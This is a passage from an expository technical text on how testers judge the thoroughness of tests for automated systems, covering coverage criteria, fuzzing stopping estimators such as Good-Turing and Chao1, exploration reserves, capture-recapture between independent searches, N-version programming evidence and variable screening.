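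NLC, a refined criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the outputs of neurons vary, both individually and together. However, its score can fall as tests are added. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues suggested ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the 10 and −10 pair comes first, and 62.5 if the other pair does. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show how much remains to be tested.

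Ren and colleagues' results show the same effect. They averaged NLC over several text-classification tasks for each combination of three language models and three attack methods. Adding 5,000 inputs that the model got wrong lowered the score in all nine comparisons. With one model, it fell from 0.188 to 0.154.

Coverage works better as a measure of variety. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the criteria responded correctly to a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and to a more even mix of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, with an increase of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Testers can also measure variety without looking at neurons. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which compresses each input into a few features and counts the combinations of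 features that the tests include. They report that its scores correlate strongly with fault detection.

### What a tester can conclude from a score

A low score for driving situations or combinations means that the tests have left out part of the defined set. The tester can remove the impossible items from the missing part and use the rest as a list of tests to run. Low neuron coverage doesn't provide a similar list, because an inactive neuron doesn't correspond to a situation that a tester could recreate. At most, low neuron coverage suggests that the tests are too similar to one another.

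Coverage can also reveal lock-in, but only if the tester counts the runs in each category. Suppose the tester in the pedestrian example divides each variable into thirds, which makes 27 cells. The 200 uniform runs at the start will almost certainly reach every cell, so coverage will be 100% even if the remaining 2,800 runs all fall along one boundary. The parameter *n* in the metric by de Gelder and colleagues lets the tester require more runs per cell. If the tester requires 50, cells far from that boundary will have only about seven, and the score will fall.

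A high score rules out very little because one passing test in a category reveals little about the rest of it, as with the grid of tests on the surgical robot. Even if ten tests chosen at random within a category all pass, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of hitting the haze pocket, the pedestrian tester needs about 110 random runs in the cell that contains it. Since the tester doesn't know which cell that is, it needs that many in each of the 27 cells, or about 3,000 in total, the same number that uniform sampling required without categories.

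## Fuzzing: estimating when a search can stop

A coverage score compares the tests with a predefined list, so it can't account for anything missing from that list. Software testers have borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how much is still undiscovered without a list. It bases the estimate on the number of things the tests have shown exactly once.

*Fuzzing* is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other errors. Böhme (2018) reported in *STADS* that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects. Each project received about the same computing time, although some fuzzing campaigns stopped making progress within hours and others kept making discoveries for days. A fuzzer doesn't stop on its own, so testers had to decide when to stop it, and they relied mostly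 on experience and guesswork.

Böhme proposed treating a fuzzing campaign like an ecological survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is one captured insect, and each kind of program behaviour, such as a path through the code or a place where the program crashes, is a *species*. A survey catches the common species many times and misses many rare ones, but ecologists can still estimate how much it has missed. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species already found carry information about the missing ones. If it took millions of inputs to find the latest few species, the rest are probably rarer still.

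### The chance that the next run is new

The *discovery probability* is the probability that the next run reveals a species not seen before. The usual estimate is

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of runs and *f*₁ is the number of *singletons*, the species seen exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. If 10,000 runs have produced 7 singletons, the estimate is 7/10,000, or 0.0007. The tester can expect about one discovery in the next 1,400 runs.

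To see why this works, take any one of the 10,000 runs and compare it with the other 9,999. It shows something that they don't only if it is the sole example of its species, which is true of 7 runs. If all the runs come from the same distribution, any of them could have been the last, so 7/10,000 estimates the chance that one more run adds something to 9,999 others. In symbols, if species *i* turns up in a run with probability *p*ᵢ, the average value of the estimate is

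Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1),

which is exactly the probability that run *n* is a discovery. The probability for run *n* + 1 is slightly lower, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

The estimate is useful even if no run has failed. An error that no run has triggered is an undiscovered species, so the chance that the next run triggers one can't exceed the discovery probability. Fuzzing researchers call this chance the *residual risk*. If a client accepts a residual risk of 1 in 100 million, the tester can keep fuzzing until the estimated discovery probability falls below 1 in 100 million. The bound covers only errors the test oracle recognises.

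A single estimate can still be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) describes repeated samples of 25 from a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs. The average estimate was 0.2928, which was higher than the average true value of 0.2766, as expected. But only 53% of the individual estimates were at least as high as the true value. A tester who needs an upper limit must add a margin for chance, especially after few runs.

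### How many species are missing

A discovery probability doesn't show how many species are left, because a chance of 0.0007 could belong to one species or to hundreds of rarer ones. For the total, testers can use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, called Chao1. It adds a term for the unseen species to the number already seen, *S*:

total ≈ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *f*₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. If a tester has seen 40 kinds of failure, 6 of them once and 3 twice, the estimate is 40 + 36/6 = 46. The tester has found about 40/46, or 87%, of them.

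The estimate depends heavily on a few sightings of rare kinds. If two of the three kinds seen twice had been seen a third time, *f*₂ would be 1 and the estimate would be 58.

The formula also gives a minimum, not a best guess. Suppose species *i* turns up λᵢ times on average. If the species are individually rare, the average number of unseen species is the sum of e^(−λᵢ), the average *f*₁ is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and twice the average *f*₂ is the sum of λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

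*f*₁² ≤ (number unseen) × 2*f*₂

for these averages, with equality only if all species are equally common. If the program had another 1,000 kinds of failure, each with a chance of one in a billion, 10,000 runs would almost certainly show none of them and the estimate would still be 46. The Good-Turing estimate would hardly be wrong in that case, because the 1,000 kinds add only one in a million to the discovery probability. A tester who wants to repair every fault would nevertheless have missed most of them.

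### A search that changes its own odds

Both formulas assume that every run is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. *Black-box* fuzzers come close to this, because they make all their inputs by randomly altering the same starting files. Most popular fuzzers are *greybox* fuzzers, which record the code each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and alters it to make further inputs. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that every saved input changes the distribution of the later ones. This causes an error in the estimates called *adaptive bias*.

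Suppose a program reads four letters, checks them one at a time and crashes if they spell a certain word. Each correct letter takes it into a new branch of code. A black-box fuzzer that types random letters finds the word with a probability of 1 in 456,976 on every run. A greybox fuzzer saves the first input with one correct letter, then the first with two, then the first with three. If it makes each new input by picking one of its four saved inputs and replacing one letter at random, its chance of finding the word has risen to

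1/4 × 1/4 × 1/26 = 1/416.

The Good-Turing estimate, by contrast, falls, because mutating a rare find produces more inputs that reach the same branch. A quarter of the inputs that the fuzzer makes from "three letters correct" change only the last letter, so that branch soon turns up again and stops being a singleton. Before long the fuzzer has reached every branch except the crash many times. The estimated discovery probability is then zero, even though a crash is likely within a few hundred runs.

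An adaptive search can also go wrong by staying in one place. Suppose the tester in the pedestrian example labels each run by what the car's software did and how the run ended. The first 200 runs are sampled uniformly and show eight kinds, three of them only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3/200, or 0.015. The other 2,800 runs follow the boundary of the corner region, where they repeat those three kinds and show no new ones. *f*₁ is then zero, so Good-Turing gives a discovery probability of zero and Chao1 gives a total of eight kinds. Both formulas imply that the search is finished, but it has never entered the haze pocket, which one uniform run in 1,000 would hit. Even if the three kinds had not turned up again, the Good-Turing estimate would have dropped to 3/3,000 because *n* had grown.

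This zero is correct as long as the search keeps following the boundary, because its next run will reveal nothing new. A discovery probability always refers to a particular way of choosing runs, and this one applies to a search that no longer explores. The greybox estimate, by contrast, is wrong about the fuzzer's own next run.

### How badly the estimates understate the risk

In his first tests, Böhme ran AFL, a greybox fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the campaigns went on, despite the adaptive bias.

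Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for black-box fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. When the estimate falls to the allowed level, a tester may need a campaign that is orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that level. According to Liyanage's account of the experiments, the researchers modified the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer to also calculate the true discovery probability, which they compared with the estimates.

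The two findings may be compatible. If the true probability is 1 in a million and the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the absolute difference is tiny, but the estimate is 100 times too low. If the discovery probability is inversely proportional to the number of runs, the tester would need 100 times as many runs before the true probability fell to the estimate.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz introduced two new classes of estimators to deal with adaptive bias. Liyanage also describes an extrapolation method. When the researchers plotted the discovery probability against the number of inputs on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the first 10,000 inputs of each campaign and extended it to a billion. For most programs, the line explained more than 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the true probability. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation,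 but the estimates are not precise. If the true values were spread evenly over six powers of ten, a line that explained 97% of the variance would still typically be wrong by a factor of two.

In 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, tried to remove the bias from the data before extrapolating. They predicted the *coverage rate*, the number of new code elements per unit of fuzzing time. A tester might stop, for example, when the fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. The method works as follows:

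1. Cut a stretch out of the campaign's record. The fuzzer's behaviour changes less within a stretch than over the whole campaign.
2. Shuffle the order of the observations in that stretch. Each code element still turns up as often as before, but the trend over time is gone, so the stretch resembles a black-box campaign.
3. Estimate the coverage rate at every point of the shuffled stretch from *f*₁ and *f*₂.
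4. Repeat this for many stretches, fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extend it into the future.

They tested it on five programs, with thirty week-long campaigns for each. On four of the five, its error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard extrapolation method from ecology, which ignores adaptive bias. In a second test, they predicted when the coverage rate would fall to a given target. On three of the programs, their predictions were significantly better, with actual coverage rates 35% to 77% closer to the target.

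This is good evidence that testers can predict how a fuzzer will continue. Testers can learn little from it about what the fuzzer will never reach, because shuffling a record can't add a region that the search didn't visit. In the pedestrian example, a shuffled stretch of the 2,800 boundary runs would contain the same repeats in a different order.

### When one run reveals a thousand things

Black-box estimates can also be far too high. The argument for *f*₁/*n* assumed that each run shows one species, but a single input usually runs many lines of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary two-part program. Nearly all inputs go through the first part, on paths of 20 to 30 code elements. The rest go through the second, on paths of about 1,000.

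After 99 runs, 4 elements have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or 0.04. The hundredth run is the first to enter the second part, and it raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The estimate rises to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. The formula estimates the coverage rate, which is the average number of new elements per run. When one decision in a program leads to a thousand lines of code, the coverage rate can be much higher than the chance that a run finds anything new.

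Their solution, which adapts an estimator by Ma and Chao, is to count runs instead of elements. The estimate becomes

(runs that contain at least one singleton) / *n*.

After 100 runs there are three such runs, so the estimate is 0.03. The leave-one-out argument applies here too. A run adds something to the others if it contains at least one element that they lack. The argument holds for independent runs, however the elements depend on one another.

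Lee and Böhme compared the two estimators on eight programs from FuzzBench, a public collection for testing fuzzers. The new estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. For residual risk, which they checked using actual bugs, its error was 10 to 100 times lower. A tester who stopped each campaign when the estimated risk fell below a set limit would waste seven times as much time with Good-Turing as with the new estimator. Wasted time here is the time spent after the right moment to stop. If that moment came after 10 hours and the tester stopped one hour late with the new estimator, they would stop seven hours late with Good-Turing, so the campaign would last 17 hours instead of 11.

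So Good-Turing is too high when one decision leads to many code elements, and too low when feedback makes new behaviour more likely than it was earlier in the campaign. A greybox campaign that counts code elements has both problems. The two errors may partly cancel, but a tester can't rely on that, because the first depends on the program and the second on the fuzzer. Lee and Böhme also tested their estimator on greybox fuzzing, and its error was up to ten times lower than Good-Turing's. But counting runs removes only the first problem. In the four-letter example, each run follows one path, so the new estimator would also give zero.

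An estimate that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high, because it leads the tester to report a safety level that the tests never reached, rather than just to fuzz for longer than necessary.

### Estimating the total

Totals are harder to check than discovery probabilities, because nobody knows how much of a large program any input can reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines the total as the number of code elements in a fuzzer's search space, so it depends on the fuzzer as well as the program. If the tester connects the fuzzer to only one of a program's functions, the rest of the code isn't part of the total, and a perfect estimator would report 100% coverage without it. Code can also go untested because the fuzzer never runs. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, this happens to several projects enrolled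 in OSS-Fuzz because they fail to build, while their developers may believe that the projects are protected.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, designed a benchmark of programs with a known number of reachable statements. They plan to generate 100 parsers, which are programs that check whether a text follows a given grammar, with an average of 100,000 lines each. Software builds each parser directly from a random grammar, so the researchers know which statements an input can reach. They also add unreachable code so that an estimator can't succeed by always estimating that 100% of the code is reachable.

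The paper is a registered report, which fixes the method before the experiment, and it contains no results. The plan is to compare 12 estimators and to fuzz each parser 100 times, for at least 24 hours each time, which adds up to at least 27 years of machine time. The hypothesis is that the true total will consistently lie within each estimator's 90% confidence interval.

It also proposes a check for real programs, where nobody knows the true total. These estimators usually group the inputs into units of, say, 15 minutes and count the units in which each code element appears. Changing the unit to 60 minutes shouldn't change the estimated total, so an estimator is unreliable if its two estimates clearly differ. Kuznetsov and colleagues had already found such differences in 2024 in a related kind of software testing.

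A second registered report, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026), covers a simple stopping rule. It sets out to test the claim that estimates become reliable once *f*₁ has fallen to the level of *f*₂. From then on, the number of singletons should be at least as large as the number of unseen species. For example, if there are 1,000 equally common species, *f*₁ and *f*₂ meet after about 2,000 runs, when about 271 species have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 never.

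But adding another 1,000 species with a chance of one in a billion each would leave *f*₁ and *f*₂ unchanged and raise the number of unseen species to 1,135. Failure pockets may well be like these extra species. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that programs can be constructed to break the rule, and want to find out whether such programs are rare in practice. They also question the 2021 analysis's conclusion that adaptive bias always shrinks over time, because the bias might level off or grow again.

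*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) compared six mathematical models of how coverage grows, using seven benchmark programs. The model that fitted the data best predicted total reachable coverage no better than existing estimators, which can be inaccurate and unstable. This makes sense because fitting the species already seen doesn't show how many remain unseen.

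The evidence conflicts on whether the estimated totals are too low or too high. The February report says that earlier evaluations found systematic underestimates, but the later study says that existing estimators often overestimate. The formulas can produce both errors. Feedback turns singletons into repeats, which lowers the estimate. Code elements that appear together raise it, sometimes greatly, because Chao1 squares *f*₁. If four elements had appeared twice in Lee and Böhme's example, the formula would estimate 1,021²/8, or about 130,000, unseen elements.

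### Species in a driving simulation

Discovery estimates would be attractive for scenario testing because, unlike the surrogate-based stopping rule in the tide example, they don't require a smooth score. They also work the same way with three variables or 30. But a tester first has to decide what counts as a species.

In fuzzing, the program's code defines the species. Scenarios with continuous variables have no natural equivalent, since no two runs have exactly the same speed and distance. If every scenario is its own species, all of them are singletons and the estimate is always 100%. Dividing the variables into cells makes the estimate depend on the size of the cells. After 3,000 uniform runs in the pedestrian example, the average estimate would be practically zero with 27 equal cells, 5% with 1,000 and 99.7% with a million. These figures don't measure anything about the car, because they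 depend only on the number of cells.

The species should therefore describe what the system did. If the only labels are "collision" and "no collision", a crash in the haze pocket counts as a repeat of the crashes in the corner region, so the pocket can never count as a discovery in the statistics. If the label also records which detection method was active and whether it lost the pedestrian, the same crash is a new species. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguished the surgical robot's failures by the path of the needle tip. The labelling rule must also be able to produce new labels, which rules out a classifier that assigns every run to an existing category, like the neural network that sorted the motorway traffic.

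If the failing score matters more than the kind of failure, a tester can extrapolate the score. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) looks for large differences in the resources a program uses to process different inputs. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, to estimate how much larger the difference could get. In the pedestrian example, a tester could similarly estimate the smallest possible gap between car and pedestrian from the smallest gaps so far. Like a search that follows near misses, this could work for the corner region but not for the haze pocket.

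The number of runs is a harder problem. With one singleton, an estimate of 1 in 100 million requires 100 million runs. A fuzzer that tests 1,000 inputs a second needs 28 hours for that many, while a simulator that takes a minute per run needs 190 years. With 3,000 simulated runs, the lowest estimate above zero is 1 in 3,000. An estimate of zero is also weak evidence, since 3,000 uniform runs still have a 5% chance of missing the haze pocket.

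The estimate covers all the undiscovered species together, whereas the formula for missing a region covers one region at a time. If the tester samples runs uniformly from the space, a discovery probability of 0.0007 means that the undiscovered species together fill 0.07% of it. If the tester samples from the operational distribution instead, 0.0007 is the chance that the next scenario in real use will show a new species, provided that the simulation is accurate.

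This calculation can include runs from the exploration reserve, because they ignore earlier results, but not adaptive runs. The tester counts the singletons among the reserve runs and divides by the number of reserve runs. If a separate adaptive search has also found some of those singletons, the tester can leave them out of the count, since they are no longer undiscovered, but only if that search never used the reserve's results. A search that started from those results would tend to find the same singletons again, and leaving them out would make the estimate too low.

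The drawback of this approach is its small sample. If the reserve is a fifth of the budget, as it was in the search before the Keyport trials, the pedestrian tester reserves 600 of its 3,000 runs. Lock-in does not affect the reserve's estimate, but 600 uniform runs have a 55% chance of missing the haze pocket.

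## Comparing independent searches of the same system

A tester can guard against lock-in with an exploration reserve or with a second search that uses a different algorithm. A reserve has a known chance of hitting a pocket of a given size. A second search may find pockets that a reserve would almost certainly miss, but the tester can't calculate in advance the chance that it will.

### The price of a reserve

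By the 3/*v* rule, a tester needs about 3,000 uniform runs for a 95% chance of hitting the haze pocket. With a budget of 10,000 runs, that is a reserve of 30%. Smaller reserves have these chances:

| Reserve | Uniform runs | Chance of hitting the haze pocket | Chance for a pocket with a tenth of its volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
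| 30% | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100% | 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The first 1,000 runs raise the chance of hitting the haze pocket from zero to 63%, while the third 1,000 add only about nine percentage points. Even if the whole budget goes to uniform runs, the chance of hitting the smaller pocket stays well below 95%.

The reserve also lowers the number of failures found. In the surgical-robot study, 89% of the genetic algorithm's tests failed, against 3% of random tests. At those rates, a 30% reserve would reduce the number of failures found from 8,900 to about 6,300. Most of the lost failures would probably be repeats, so the loss matters less than it seems.

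### Building a reserve into a search

The simplest method is an *ε-greedy* rule. With a small probability ε, the algorithm picks the next scenario at random. Otherwise it picks the one its model rates highest. If ε is 0.1 and the random picks cover the whole space evenly, 10,000 runs include a reserve of about 1,000 random runs.

A *defensive mixture* does the same for searches that estimate a failure probability. Such a search learns a distribution concentrated on failures, and draws each scenario from

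(1 − ε) × learned distribution + ε × fixed broad distribution.

Because this oversamples dangerous scenarios, the search weights each failure by its probability in use divided by its probability in the search. If the fixed part is the operational distribution, no weight can exceed 1/ε, which is ten when ε = 0.1. Without this limit, one failure found late in a rarely sampled region could outweigh all the others. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) relies on bounded weights for its statistical guarantee.

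*Random restarts*, which begin the search again from a new random scenario, contain only a small reserve because only the starting points are chosen without using earlier results. Fifty restarts of 200 runs each use the whole budget of 10,000, but the chance that at least one starts in the haze pocket is only 5%. Restarts work better for a region whose surroundings slope towards it, since a start anywhere on the slope is enough to find it.

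### A reserve can find regions that the search then loses

In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) start with a reserve of 30% to 50% and shrink it to between 5% and 15%. They warn that too small a reserve may miss failure regions and too large a reserve slows learning. The reserve draws from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. In one of their examples, the failures fill two distant discs. Ordinary sampling hits a given disc about once in 400,000 draws, while a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 would hit it about once in 700.

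This advantage disappears when there are many variables. With 100 variables, fewer than two in a million Cauchy draws would have every variable within five standard deviations of its mean, so almost the whole reserve would go to scenarios that never occur.

Helal and Elvira also tested a system much like Breitung's four-region example. Their learned distribution is a mixture of several components, each of which can settle on a different region. The typical error in the failure probability was 2% with four components and 49% with two. The larger error is about what one would expect if the mixture had covered only two of four equally important regions. With two components, using twenty times as many runs per step as in their smallest test reduced the error only from 51% to 38%.

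The reserve probably hit all four regions many times, because about 13% of draws from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 would be failures in this example. But the two components apparently couldn't represent all four regions, and the final estimate uses only the learned distribution. A tester should therefore record the reserve's failures separately, regardless of how the search uses them.

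None of these results isolates the effect of the reserve. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, claim better accuracy and stability after adding a broad component whose share shrinks during the search, but they also changed how the algorithm removes superfluous components. De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *Greed is Good*, found that ε-greedy rules generally did at least as well as conventional ones on ten test problems, and better on those with more variables. They were looking for the single best point, so their results don't show how many separate failure regions such a rule would find.

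### Estimating what both searches missed

When two searches have explored the same system, the overlap between their finds can indicate how many regions both missed. Biologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. For failure regions, the formula is

total ≈ (regions found by A × regions found by B) / (regions found by both).

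If search A finds 12 failure regions and search B finds 10, with 8 in common, B has found two thirds of A's regions. If B's 10 regions are also two thirds of all the regions, there are 15 in total. The two searches together have found 14, so one remains to be found.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of capture-recapture in software to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that artificial defects be planted to serve as the marked animals. A year later, Basin used the defects found by a first tester instead. Critics later argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, and planted failure regions could have the same problem.

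The formula assumes every region is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 10 large regions, which each search finds with probability 0.9, and 10 small ones, which each search finds with probability 0.05. On average, each search finds 9.5 regions and the overlap is 8.1. The estimate is 9.5 × 9.5 / 8.1, or about 11 regions, although there are 20. Together the searches find 10.9 regions on average, so the tester would conclude that almost nothing is missing when true region recall is only 54%.

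Unequal regions cause this error only if the same ones are easy for both searches. If search A finds region *i* with probability *a*ᵢ and search B finds it independently with probability *b*ᵢ, the average counts give an estimate of

Σ*a*ᵢ × Σ*b*ᵢ / Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

This is too low if *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ tend to be high for the same regions, correct if they are uncorrelated, and too high if each search is good at what the other misses. Here is what happens if the tester keeps the first search and changes the second:

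| Second search | Chance of finding a large region | Chance of finding a pocket | Expected overlap | Estimated total (true total 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 0.9 | 0.05 | 8.1 | 11 |
| Equally good at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 20 |
| Opposite strengths | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 |

A tester could try to avoid the problem by estimating large regions and pockets separately, as some inspection studies group defects by how easy they are to detect. This works for the large regions, but the two searches have a 97.5% chance of finding no pockets in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

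### Evidence from software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at NASA had read independently. They formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared the results of six estimators with the true totals. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four readers, no estimator was satisfactory. They recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three readers its median error was still −27%.

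For two searches, the simplest jackknife adds half the number of regions that only one search found. In the example with 20 regions, this raises the estimate from 11 to 12. Four searches with the same strengths would raise it to about 13.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife but that experience with practical use was lacking.

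Testers of driving systems also have difficulty deciding whether two searches have found the same region. In the first example above, if the tester fails to recognise two of the eight shared regions as shared, the estimate rises from 15 to 20. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding driving failures, compares the vehicles' positions and speeds shortly before each collision. *Dynasto* notes that two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions can look like separate failures, so it also uses rules that describe the manoeuvre, such as another car braking ahead in the same lane. Broader rules cause the opposite error if they merge the haze pocket with the corner region.

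### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Two teams that work separately can still overlook the same things. The best-known evidence comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

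Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. A version from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a version from Virginia failed on 94 of those, although the Virginia version failed on only 0.23% of all inputs.

Some of these coincidences came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

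Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Both explanations could apply to searches. A failure region is hard to find for any search that follows the score if the scores around it don't slope toward it. And once engineers have repaired the failures that are easy to find, the remaining ones are more likely to be those that all the usual methods miss.

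The programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson don't claim that the result applies to every program. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. For searches, a benchmark with planted failure regions could at least show whether two algorithms miss the same ones.

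Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. A tester could also use language models to produce extra search algorithms, but adding more algorithms wouldn't make their blind spots independent.

### Which differences between searches matter

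New random starting points help when a search loses regions by chance. In Breitung's four-region example, one run found 73% of the regions on average, so two independent runs together would find about 93%. New starting points help less when the score steers most runs in the same direction. In the bent-lines example, 77% of runs missed the main region, so there is still a 7% chance that ten independent runs would all miss it.

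**Score function.** Changing the score can lead the same algorithm to a different region, as in Breitung's example with the S-shaped curve. A genetic algorithm and a surrogate-based search would probably both miss the haze pocket if they both used the car's distance from the pedestrian as the score. A score that records how long the software fails to detect the pedestrian could rise even in scenarios where the car still brakes in time, which would guide either algorithm toward the pocket.

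**Simulator.** A second simulator can expose failures that the first one misses and reveal false ones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used fuzzing to find failures in drone software and tried to reproduce six of them in the field. Four occurred again, and the other two apparently came from a poor simulation of the *geofence*, the virtual boundary that limits where the drone may fly.

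Capture-recapture also assumes that both searches sample from the same set of regions, which isn't true if they use different simulators. A failure that exists in only one simulator can't be found by both searches, so it inflates the estimate. In the example with 12 and 10 finds, if two of A's finds exist only in A's simulator, removing them lowers the estimate from 15 to 12.5.

If only one search's scenario encoding lets a pedestrian stop and turn back, the tester should exclude failures that depend on this from the capture-recapture calculation, because the other search could not have found them. If both searches encode scenarios with the same three variables, the estimate covers only failure regions that those variables can express, no matter how different the algorithms are.

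### What competitions between test generators measure

Tool competitions are useful for studying overlap because several tools test the same system. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) compared four test generators and a random baseline on car assistants that use language models to answer questions from the owner's manual. The tests were meant to make the assistants leave out safety warnings. One tool favoured warnings it had not yet explored, while another returned more often to warnings that had already produced failures. Such different strategies could complement each other, but the tools' average scores can't show whether they found the same missing warnings.

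*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) gave five tools 36 collections of tests that had already run on simulated self-driving cars. Three generators produced the tests, but one of them, FreneticV, extends another, Frenetic, so the three probably don't miss failures independently. Each collection has a single generator, driving-software setting and test oracle, so researchers could compare the generators' failures across collections with the same setting and oracle.

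Success rates alone don't show how much the tasks solved by different tools overlap. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025) lists success rates from 33% to 100% for ten tools in ARCH, a competition in finding inputs that make a simulated control system violate its requirements. If two tools with rates of 75% and 79% had attempted the same tasks, together they could have solved anywhere from 79% to all of them. The paper's own tool solved 85% of its tasks, including three based on an example in which other tools had found no violation. The other tools' failure was therefore weak evidence that no violation existed.

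The surgical-robot study allows a direct comparison of what two searches found on one system. The genetic algorithm found all seven recorded ways of failing, and random testing found six of those seven. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 7 × 6 / 6 = 7, the number already recorded. The formula always gives the larger count when one search has found everything the other found, so this estimate can't show whether both searches missed other ways of failing.

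Competitions could provide better evidence without any extra simulation by publishing which tools found each failure, as inspection studies do for readers and defects.

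## Screening out scenario variables before the search

Two searches with different algorithms, scores and simulators can still miss the same failure region if the tester removed a variable before either search started. Testers often remove variables deliberately through *screening*, in which they measure how strongly each variable affects the score, keep the influential variables and fix the rest at one value, such as the middle of the range. *Efficient Simulation Based Calibration of Automated Driving Functions Based on Sensitivity* (Fraikin et al., 2020) describes this as the usual way to apply such measurements before an optimisation.

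Searching over fewer variables takes far less computation, and testers justify dropping some by the *parsimony principle*, which holds that a few inputs usually determine most of the output. Demirhan, Georgiou and colleagues (2021), in *Factor screening for binary responses from combat simulations*, accept the principle as a reason for screening but call the support for it anecdotal. The principle doesn't always hold. In *Bayesian Calibration for Activity Based Models* (2022), screening a transport simulator showed that every variable mattered and that many probably interacted, so the researchers kept them all. Screening can help where the principle does hold, and *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that it made some search methods better at finding critical motorway scenarios.

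### Morris screening and Sobol indices

*Morris screening* changes one variable at a time. The tester picks a random scenario, runs it, moves one variable by a fixed step and runs it again. The *elementary effect* of that variable is

(score after the step − score before) / size of the step.

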